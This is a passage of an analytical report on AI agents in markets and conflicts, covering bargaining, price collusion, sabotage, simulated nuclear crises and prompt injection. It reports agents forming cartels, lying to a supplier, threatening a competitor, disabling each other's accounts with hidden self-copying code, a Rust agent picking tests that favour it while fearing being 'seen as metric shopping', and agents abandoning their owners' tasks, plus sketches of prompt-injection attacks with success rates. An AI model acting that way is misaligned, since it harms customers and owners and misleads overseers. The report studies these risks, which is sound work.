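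Competition for better agents can also waste money. Suppose the bicycle would sell for 50 if both owners used ordinary agents, and each owner would gain 20. A stronger agent costs 3, and it moves the price by 5 in its owner's favour if the other owner doesn't have one. An owner who upgrades alone gains 22, and the other gains 15. The other owner then does better by upgrading too, which returns the price to 50 and leaves each with 17. This is another social dilemma, in which the owners spend 6 of their combined gain of 40 on agents whose advantages cancel out. The waste would be smaller if stronger agents also completed more worthwhile deals, as Opus may have done in Project Deal.

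Giving everyone the same model would not make the results equal. In the study by Imas and colleagues mentioned earlier, different people wrote prompts for the same model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that delegation amplified the differences between those people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that results varied more than when people negotiated directly. People who can describe clearly what they want, or who know something about negotiation, may therefore gain more from an agent.

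On the other hand, many people bargain badly or never try. A cheap agent can help them if it bargains better than they would alone, even if it is worse than the best agents. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for people who can't afford an expert. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect users to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, so some people may reasonably accept a slightly worse price to avoid haggling. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

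Zhu and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Even when DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, the weak buying agents got average discounts of 3% to 5% off the retail price, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-R1 as a buyer. Someone who would otherwise have paid full price would have been better off using any of them.

But that comparison assumes that the retail price stays the same. A fixed price protects people who are bad at bargaining, because everyone pays the same. If most customers had negotiating agents, a shop would have a reason to raise its listed price and let the strong agents bargain it back down. For example, a shop that used to sell the bicycle to everyone for 55 might now list it at 68. A customer with a strong agent pays 50, one with a weak agent pays 62, and one with no agent pays 68. The weak agent saves its owner 6 compared with having no agent, but the owner still pays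 7 more than before anyone had one. None of these experiments tests whether shops would do this, because their sellers either set asking prices for a single market or work from a retail price that the researchers supplied. Most shopping agents still face a fixed price at the checkout, so the question will matter more if negotiated prices become common.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats it as an open question whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequalities. It argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. It also discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents: giving everyone a basic service, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Certification would stop a strong agent from exploiting a weak one, but it could also shut people with weak agents out of the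 largest shops, if those shops use the strongest agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly between agents. An auction would make skill at haggling less important, although an owner with more money could still outbid the rest.

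## Price collusion between sellers' agents

When competing sellers' agents cooperate, the sellers gain at their customers' expense. Suppose three shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10. Every day, 60 customers would pay up to 20 for it and another 40 would pay up to 14. They all buy from the cheapest shop, and split evenly if prices are equal. If every shop charges 20, only the 60 customers willing to pay that much buy, and each shop makes a daily profit of 200. A shop that cuts its price to 19.99 gets all 60 customers and makes about 600. The other two then have a reason to go lower, and the shops keep undercutting each other until the price is about 10. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

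At a price of 10, all 100 customers buy, and together they gain 760. At a price of 20, only 60 buy, customers gain nothing, and the shops earn 600 in total. Customers therefore lose 160 more than the shops earn, because the higher price prevents 40 worthwhile sales.

From the shops' point of view this is a social dilemma, in which cooperating means charging 20. If they compete every day, the condition for cooperation in repeated games applies. With n shops, the payoff for undercutting is about 600 once, the payoff for cooperating is 600/n, and the payoff in a price war is 0. The weight on the future must then be at least

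w ≥ 1 − 1/n,

which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

These thresholds are easy to meet if rivals respond quickly. For a shop that discounts the future by 5% a year and whose rivals react the next day, w is about 0.9999, which would be high enough to sustain collusion among more than 7,000 sellers. In practice, collusion is difficult because the sellers also have to settle on a price, notice when someone undercuts it, and respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable.

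Sellers' agents can collude explicitly, by exchanging promises about prices. They can also collude tacitly, without promises, when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut. Customers pay the same either way, but competition law treats the two very differently. Showing tacit collusion requires looking at how far prices are above the competitive level, and why. Matching prices are not enough, since sellers in fierce competition also end up with identical prices.

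### Simple pricing algorithms

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs much simpler than language models can learn to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much profit each possible price will bring in the long run, given the latest prices in the market. It tries prices at random at first, corrects its estimates as profits come in, and settles on the prices that seem best. When these programs competed in a simulated market, prices ended up above the competitive level. The programs also punished price cuts, though nobody had programmed them to do so. If one cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds.

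Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a real company would lose money during that time. A competitor that understood the programs could also exploit them.

The German petrol stations mentioned earlier provide evidence from real markets. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. There was no public record of which stations used it, so Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped a lone adopter too, so this pattern suggests that competition weakened. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see what the software did.

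### Language models that set prices

The sceptics' first objection doesn't apply to a language model, because it has learned a lot about pricing from its training data before it sets its first price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that a company can use one in many markets by giving it instructions in ordinary language.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this with two GPT-4 agents, each setting prices for a different firm over 300 rounds. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and left themselves notes for the next round. They could not message each other and were not told that the competitor was a machine. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude, avoid price wars or retaliate.

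The two products differed slightly, so some customers would stay with the more expensive one, and prices would stay above cost even under full competition. For a unit cost of 1, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47. A single company that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. At that price, the two firms together would sell 73 units per round instead of 94, and each would earn about 50% more profit.

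Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Average prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first version, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. An owner could write either prompt without thinking of collusion, so a ban on telling agents to collude would not have prevented these prices.

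High prices might only mean that the agents started high and never tried lower prices. To find out why prices stayed up, the researchers searched the agents' notes and found 239 sentences about price wars, 221 of which were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reran the games from various early rounds, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had with their own notes, which shows that such concerns can raise prices. But the notes contained more than 88,000 sentences, so explicit worry about price wars was rare and probably isn't the whole explanation.

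The agents' prices also followed the pattern that theory predicts for tacit collusion. On average, an agent responded to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, and this response faded over several rounds. The response was stronger with the prompt that led to higher prices.

GPT-4 is now very old, but Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when they added random noise to the market, made demand for the two products unequal, or had the firms use different kinds of pricing agent.

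#### Private channels and public prices

Anthropic tested larger groups in an experiment it reported in August 2026. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. Some agents could talk through a private channel, and these began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic does not report what the minimum prices were or how long the agents kept to them, so it is unclear how much customers would have lost.

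When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, and attributes it partly to the agents' similarity. That may be right, but it is hard to judge without knowing what the prices were. If all eight agents charge 15, they are probably colluding, but at 10.01 they are competing about as hard as they can. The agreed minimum prices are stronger evidence, because competing sellers have no reason to set them.

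The agent that warned of a price war also offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Sellers can collude this way by dividing the market instead of fixing a price. If three shops all sell coffee, tea and juice, and each keeps only a different one, every shop has a monopoly, and an inspector looking for identical prices would find nothing. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models can divide a market this way when they decide how much of several products to supply.

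### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The most elaborate tests come from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models run businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year. They find suppliers, order stock, set prices and can email one another. Anthropic quotes the agents' prompt in its system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. The agents' goal in the prompt is to maximise their profits relative to their competitors'. The prompt also includes a warning that only the most profitable agents will continue operating after a year and the others will be shut down.

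The goal of finishing ahead of the other agents ought to discourage cartels, because a price agreement that raises every agent's profit equally doesn't put any of them ahead. The year's known end should also discourage them, because nobody can punish a seller after that for breaking an agreement.

Yet in a February 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the fan site Claude World. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives the same price for water but describes an agreement with only one rival. Opus 4.6 also lied to a supplier about buying exclusively from it, and got a 40% discount.

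An early version of Mythos Preview went further by turning a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatening to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs did not see this from Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and it never tested the final version of Mythos Preview. Threatening a competitor this way might leave customers no better off than a voluntary cartel would, but it also harms the competitor's owner.

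#### What changed when Anthropic changed the training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces part of the problem to the training of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which had practised business skills and resisting agents that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour, but it was easier to scam and got worse deals from other agents. In the version of the test without rival sellers, it made much less money than Opus 4.7 from the same starting balance of $500.

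| Model | Final balance, maximum effort | Final balance, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Owners would notice this difference, so a developer has a commercial reason to bring such training back. Anthropic wrote that it was working on training to improve a model's business skills while keeping it ethical. It does not report an experiment that varied only this training, so other differences between the two models may explain some of the improvement.

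Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and found no deception or power-seeking of the kind seen in those models. Anderson (2026) therefore overstated the change in cartel behaviour when writing, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that the lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

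The next model, Claude Fable 5, colluded even more. In five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

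Fable 5 colluded but still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. It also knew that price-fixing was wrong. In one run it ruled out the practice as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks the model's awareness of being in a simulation often helped it justify such behaviour, since no real customer would pay more. A model that believed its customers were real might therefore behave better, though it would be unwise to count on this.

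#### When the cartel members cheat

Agents that agree to fix prices sometimes break the agreement. In a test from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

As with the three shops, Sol could hope to take most of the others' customers by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. But Opus 5, not Sol, finished with the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

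For customers, Sol's price cut is only partly reassuring. At $2.14 they still pay 64 cents more than the drink costs the seller, and they benefit much more if the cheating sets off a price war. It is also unclear how far the result applies to real sellers. They usually want high profits whether or not a rival earns more, and their competition has no end date, so they have more reason to keep their promises than the agents in the Arena did.

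### Why collusion may be harder in real markets

All the experiments with language models used simulated markets with at most eight sellers, and the sellers usually had the same costs. When costs differ, sellers find it harder to agree on a price, because the one with the lowest costs wants a lower price than the rest. A single seller can also ruin a cartel by refusing to join, as GPT-5.5 did in Andon Labs' tests. If developers trained their models to refuse, a market would need only one such agent with enough stock to keep prices down. But an owner who wanted a share of the cartel's profits could switch to another model.

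Entry by new sellers is probably the most important difference. When three shops charge 20 for something that costs 10, a fourth has a reason to open and charge 19. AI agents could make this easier, since a small company can run a shop with fewer staff. But the new shop could also join the cartel, in which case each of the four would earn 150 a day instead of 200 and customers would still pay 20. If running a shop cost 50 a day, new ones could keep opening until there were twelve. The profits would then be gone, and customers would be paying for nine unnecessary shops. A cartel of twelve is harder to sustain than one of three, but the required weight on the future is still only 0.92.

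Customers' own agents could make collusion harder or easier. An agent that compares every shop's price makes undercutting more rewarding, because a small discount wins more customers. But published prices that machines can read also let rival sellers detect a discount within seconds, so an undercutter gains very little before they match it. Secret discounts, negotiated one customer at a time, are harder to detect and may be a better defence against collusion.

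Outside simulations, companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, according to research cited by Fish and colleagues. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has also grown more than tenfold since 2010. Neither fact shows collusion, because a company can raise its markup just by learning which customers will pay more. Some companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Collusion depends more on how these tools respond to competitors' prices than on how many companies use them.

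### How competition law treats colluding agents

American and European law both focus on agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever the justification. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and also "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Neither law forbids a company from watching its rivals' prices and responding to them independently.

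The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude. If two companies used such agents in good faith, their high prices would probably be legal in both places, even though customers would lose as much as they would to a cartel charging the same prices. European law also bans the abuse of a dominant position, which several companies can hold together, but it is difficult to prove that they do from parallel prices alone.

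The minimum prices in Anthropic's experiment are different because the agents made each other explicit promises. If human sales managers had written those messages, the case would be simple. It is less clear whether an AI agent's promise counts as its owner's when no person ordered it or knew about it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest that it does. They treat a pricing algorithm as under the company's control, much like an employee, so a company cannot escape liability by blaming the algorithm. A company can also break European law by merely receiving a rival's pricing plans and carrying on without objecting, which is a risk for an owner who never reads the agent's email.

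American courts hold companies responsible for price-fixing by their employees, sometimes even when it breaks company policy. They have not settled whether the same reasoning applies to AI agents. If no person knew of the agreement, criminal charges would be harder to bring than civil ones, since a criminal case generally requires intent. An offer to fix prices can also be illegal even if nobody accepts it, because the Federal Trade Commission treats such an invitation as an unfair method of competition.

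Officials have made clear that they will not accept ignorance as a defence. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what the department expects of companies' compliance efforts, not a court ruling on liability.

Explicit collusion may be easier to prove between agents than between people, who can meet in person and leave no record. Agents' emails and written reasoning are usually stored, and a note in which an agent calls its own plan "technically collusion" would give a prosecutor very strong evidence. Anderson warns, however, that training agents against visible misbehaviour could teach them to coordinate through hidden messages instead.

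Companies also have a legal reason to keep their pricing methods secret. The law firm Winston & Strawn advised clients in 2023 not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because a regulator could interpret it as a signal to competitors. The advice is sensible for each company, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the software keeps prices high.

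## Sabotage and escalation between agents with incompatible goals

Agents with clashing tasks can fight over something they could have shared. For example, two agents with different owners might need the same server, which can run only one of their jobs at a time. They could take turns. But if each keeps stopping the other's job, both lose computing time, and neither is sure to get more of the server than it would have by taking turns.

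Political scientists have long asked why two sides fight wars that destroy part of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that an explanation must show why the two sides couldn't find a deal both would have preferred, and not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

### The bargaining model of conflict

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs them c_A and c_B. On average, a fight is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer a peaceful split if A's share is

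more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B.

If A would win a prize worth 1 with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. For example, if A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, each gets 0.1 more than it would by fighting.

The width of this range is the total value lost by fighting, here 0.2, so whenever fighting loses any value, some deal is better for both sides than fighting. This holds if neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and the prize can be divided.

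#### Private information

Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.8 and B thinks it would win with probability 0.7, A wants at least 0.7 of what is in dispute and B wants at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole. They could correct this by comparing what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and to hide any plan that would stop working if the other side knew about it.

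A fight can also start when the two sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose both know that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A thinks a fight is equally likely to cost B 0.1 or 0.35. A can safely demand just under 0.7. If it demands 0.94, B gives in if its costs are high and fights if they are low. A then gets 0.72 on average, so it does slightly better by accepting a 50% risk of a fight. As with the bicycle buyer's limit, B can't prevent this just by announcing that its costs are low.

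To be believed, B has to take a risk that it wouldn't take if it had a lot to lose from a conflict. Governments may move troops, for example, but Fearon notes that such signals can make war more likely.

#### Promises that neither side can trust

Two sides that understand each other perfectly may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

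Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, as before. A can get 0.7 on average by attacking first, so it will accept a peaceful split only if its share is at least 0.7. B can get 0.5 on average by attacking first, so it will accept only if A's share is at most 0.5, and no split satisfies both. The threat of retaliation in later rounds, which can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't help here if the loser of the first fight is permanently eliminated.

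Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every deal between states. This advantage may be a bigger problem for software agents, because an agent that can revoke another's access to a shared computer may win with a single command.

A similar problem arises when one side is about to become stronger, for example because it will soon get administrator access. Suppose A and B have a new prize of 1 to divide on each of two days. If they fight, each loses 0.1 and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.2 today but 0.8 tomorrow. If they wait, A can demand nearly 0.9 tomorrow, so B gets only about 1.1 over the two days even if A gives up the whole prize today. B would get 1.5 on average by attacking now. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 0.8 each day, but A can't commit to not asking for more tomorrow.

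#### Goals that cannot be divided

If two owners each want a shared program rewritten in a different language, there may be no halfway point. Fearon found the lack of a halfway point less convincing than the other explanations for war, because the two sides can usually trade money or favours, take turns, or draw lots. He cites a report that Mafia families used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

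AI agents could run a lottery in seconds. But an agent told only to finish a task may have no authority to sell the task or risk it in a lottery, and an agent that loses the draw could still start fighting.

### Threats and extortion

An agent can also threaten harm to extract a payment. Suppose that if A deletes B's work, B loses 10 and A loses 1. A demands 6 to leave the work alone. B would lose less by paying than by having the work deleted. But if B refuses, A only loses by carrying out the threat, so B has a reason to doubt that A would do it.

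A's owner can remove that doubt by using an agent known to punish every refusal, just as a firm can gain from an agent known to value sales. B's owner can respond by telling its agent never to pay, which makes threats pointless if A's owner learns of it in time. If each owner gives its instruction without knowing the other's, A deletes the work and the two owners lose 11 between them.

An agent that wants to finish ahead of its rivals can make believable threats without being told to, because it gains whenever it hurts a rival more than itself. Agents had this goal in Vending-Bench Arena, where an early version of Mythos Preview threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies.

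### Three agents and one program

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, agents fought each other although nobody had told them to. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own computer, and Anthropic told each copy to convert a Python program on a fourth computer to a different language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

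With every model, the agents found their work disappearing, quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some of these programs copied themselves, and some agents disguised their code as another agent's.

An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, or in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

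The agents made peace once they realised the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Many then removed their malicious code, wrote apologies and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden from the others.

But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so the 98% must include some episodes in which one agent had already won by force. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access. It noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. If an owner misses a deadline before access is restored, restoring it doesn't undo all the harm.

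#### What caused the fighting

Much of the fighting probably happened because the agents did not know about one another's tasks. They had little reason to hide their own, so an early message might have prevented many of the fights. Fearon's model better explains why the fights were hard to stop than why they started. Each agent could lose its access at any moment, so waiting was risky, and the program could not end up in three languages.

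The set-up also made sabotage easy, because agents had enough control over the shared computer to lock one another out. Companies would rarely give each other's agents that much access. A more realistic set-up would be a shared online document, or a marketplace where one agent can get another suspended by reporting it.

Anthropic tested only groups of identical Claude models. An agent may reach a truce more easily with a copy that reasons the same way, so agents from different developers might do worse. Asking a person to step in works best when that person has authority over all the agents. If the agents have different owners, the owners may continue the argument.

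#### What a truce costs the owners

A truce can still leave owners without what they asked for. If all three agents stop working, none of the three conversions gets done. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead agreed to write the program in all three languages and keep the version that performed best. The Rust version won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up their owners' tasks.

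Such a contest is one way to settle a conflict over a goal that can't be divided. It wastes much less effort than fighting, and each agent starts with some chance of winning. But the Rust agent had looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust, and warned itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". An owner who needed TypeScript because its staff knew no other language would also have lost a speed contest it never agreed to enter.

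It's hard to say what the losing agents should have done. Refusing every compromise would have prolonged the fight, but an owner can't rely on an agent that trades away its task without asking. The safest choice is probably to stop and ask the owner, though having to do this often would make agents less useful.

### When agents can attack first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how models behave when they can gain by striking first. In each round, agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four conditions, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model.

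| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, number of rounds unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, number of rounds unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages, number of rounds unknown | 42.5% |

In the first condition, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round. GPT-5 wrote in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is the same reasoning as the gunslingers'. With a known last round, many agents worked backwards from it and concluded that they should attack at once.

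Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely simply because one more agent could start it. But individual agents also became more aggressive, with 62% attacking at some point in three-agent games, compared with 49% in two-agent games.

The drop in attacks when agents could send messages came almost entirely in the first round, before any messages had arrived. The agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or the new prompt may have made them think more about cooperation. Of the attacks that still happened, 79% were by one agent against an opponent that did nothing, so believing a promise of peace remained risky.

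These attacks may not have been mistakes. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes but gave them no numerical values, so an agent could not work out whether many peaceful rounds were worth more than one successful attack.

### Simulated military crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These simulations involve governments rather than ordinary owners, but they test how models respond to threats when no authority can enforce an agreement.

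*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues from 2024. Eight agents represented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a war. Some runs began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at first, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally launched violent or even nuclear attacks. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now very old.

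In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent reduce its aggression only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

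Credible threats did not prevent escalation. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time. When two copies of Claude played each other, both rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. In Fearon's terms, a credible threat reduces uncertainty about the other side's resolve, but it doesn't give either side a way to promise restraint.

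GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against other models. When it had a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Testing it only without deadlines would therefore have made it look much safer than it was. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

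Some of the escalation was accidental. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these replacements. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

The set-up probably encouraged some of this aggression. The prompts described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a statement that the players' opportunity might not come again. Every game also had a winner and a loser, which left little reason to make concessions. In Fearon's model, by contrast, both sides can do better by settling than by fighting. The study had only 21 games and no human players, so it's unclear how much worse the models did than people would have.

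Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found more restraint in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models what a country should do in 151 situations written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about a crisis or war, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model.

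Part of the gap between the two studies may come from their formats. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's players responded to each other over many turns, and each escalation gave the opponent a reason to escalate further. An agent can therefore seem moderate when asked for advice and still end up in a serious conflict.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

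The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format excluded options such as a conditional offer or a private message. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions about crises, the models chose it 19% of the time. Jensen and colleagues report that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

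### Whether better models will solve this

Better models should get into fewer conflicts through misunderstanding. Anthropic's older models kept escalating because they did not consider that the other agents might have their own goals, while the newer ones usually worked this out. If most conflicts between agents start as this one did, between honest agents that don't know each other's instructions, this improvement could prevent much of the harm.

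But greater capability doesn't reliably make a model more peaceful. Anthropic found that its most capable models could also take forceful action faster. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 was involved in an attack in 96.3% of games and the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 75%. The Claude Sonnet model had no attacks in the basic two-player games, but all of its games ended in an attack when it knew which round was last.

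Some models also fail to cooperate when they have no reason to compete. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a game in which agents need information that other agents hold and can share at no loss to themselves. Some of the eight models tested withheld information even though their instructions were to maximise the group's success. Better training may reduce problems like this, since the agents gain nothing by withholding.

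Conflicts that arise because agents can't trust each other's promises will be harder to prevent. In Fearon's model, two perfectly rational sides still fight if striking first gives a large enough advantage. A more intelligent agent would notice this advantage sooner. To avoid conflict, it would need a way to make its promises binding, or an environment in which no agent can lock out another.

Training an agent to make peace can also make it easier to exploit. Anderson argues that developers want agents that resist exploitation but don't start needless fights, and that nobody yet knows how to balance the two. The agents in Anthropic's experiment eventually concluded, correctly, that the others meant no harm. But an agent that always assumed this would offer the same truce to an agent whose owner had sent it to destroy the program.

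## Malicious agents that deceive or exploit others

Some owners will use agents to steal from other people, sabotage their work or spread lies. A merely selfish agent has no reason to hurt anyone once doing so no longer benefits it or its owner, but an agent sent to cause damage may keep going even when this harms its own owner.

Suppose a woman's agent reads her email, books her travel and can make payments. A hostile agent could tell it that the hotel it prefers has closed, or send it a message pretending to be her employer. It could also post a hotel review containing an order to send a deposit somewhere, hoping her agent will obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If her agent belongs to a group that shares tips about cheap rooms, the hostile agent could join, book the rooms that others find and never share a tip itself.

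### Why agents are easy to exploit

A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page as one long text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as a built-in feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

Training adds to the problem because developers reward models for following requests. This makes sense for a chatbot that receives messages only from its user, but an agent with an email address can receive them from anyone.

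Agents also mostly deal with strangers. Anthropic points out that they don't yet have reputations, courts or colleagues with long memories to protect them. A human shopkeeper can remember a customer who paid with a bad cheque and warn the shop next door.

An attacker can also keep trying until an attack works. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) cites an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5 with the same number of attempts, and 58.4% for the small Haiku 4.5 after only ten.

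If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 4.6, this makes p about 0.24%, or one in 400. An owner might accept that risk for a single email, but over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 91%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures, and a model that resists a trick once may resist it every time. Newer models are usually harder to fool. But an attacker can practise on the model the victim uses without the victim seeing the failures.

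### Lies between models

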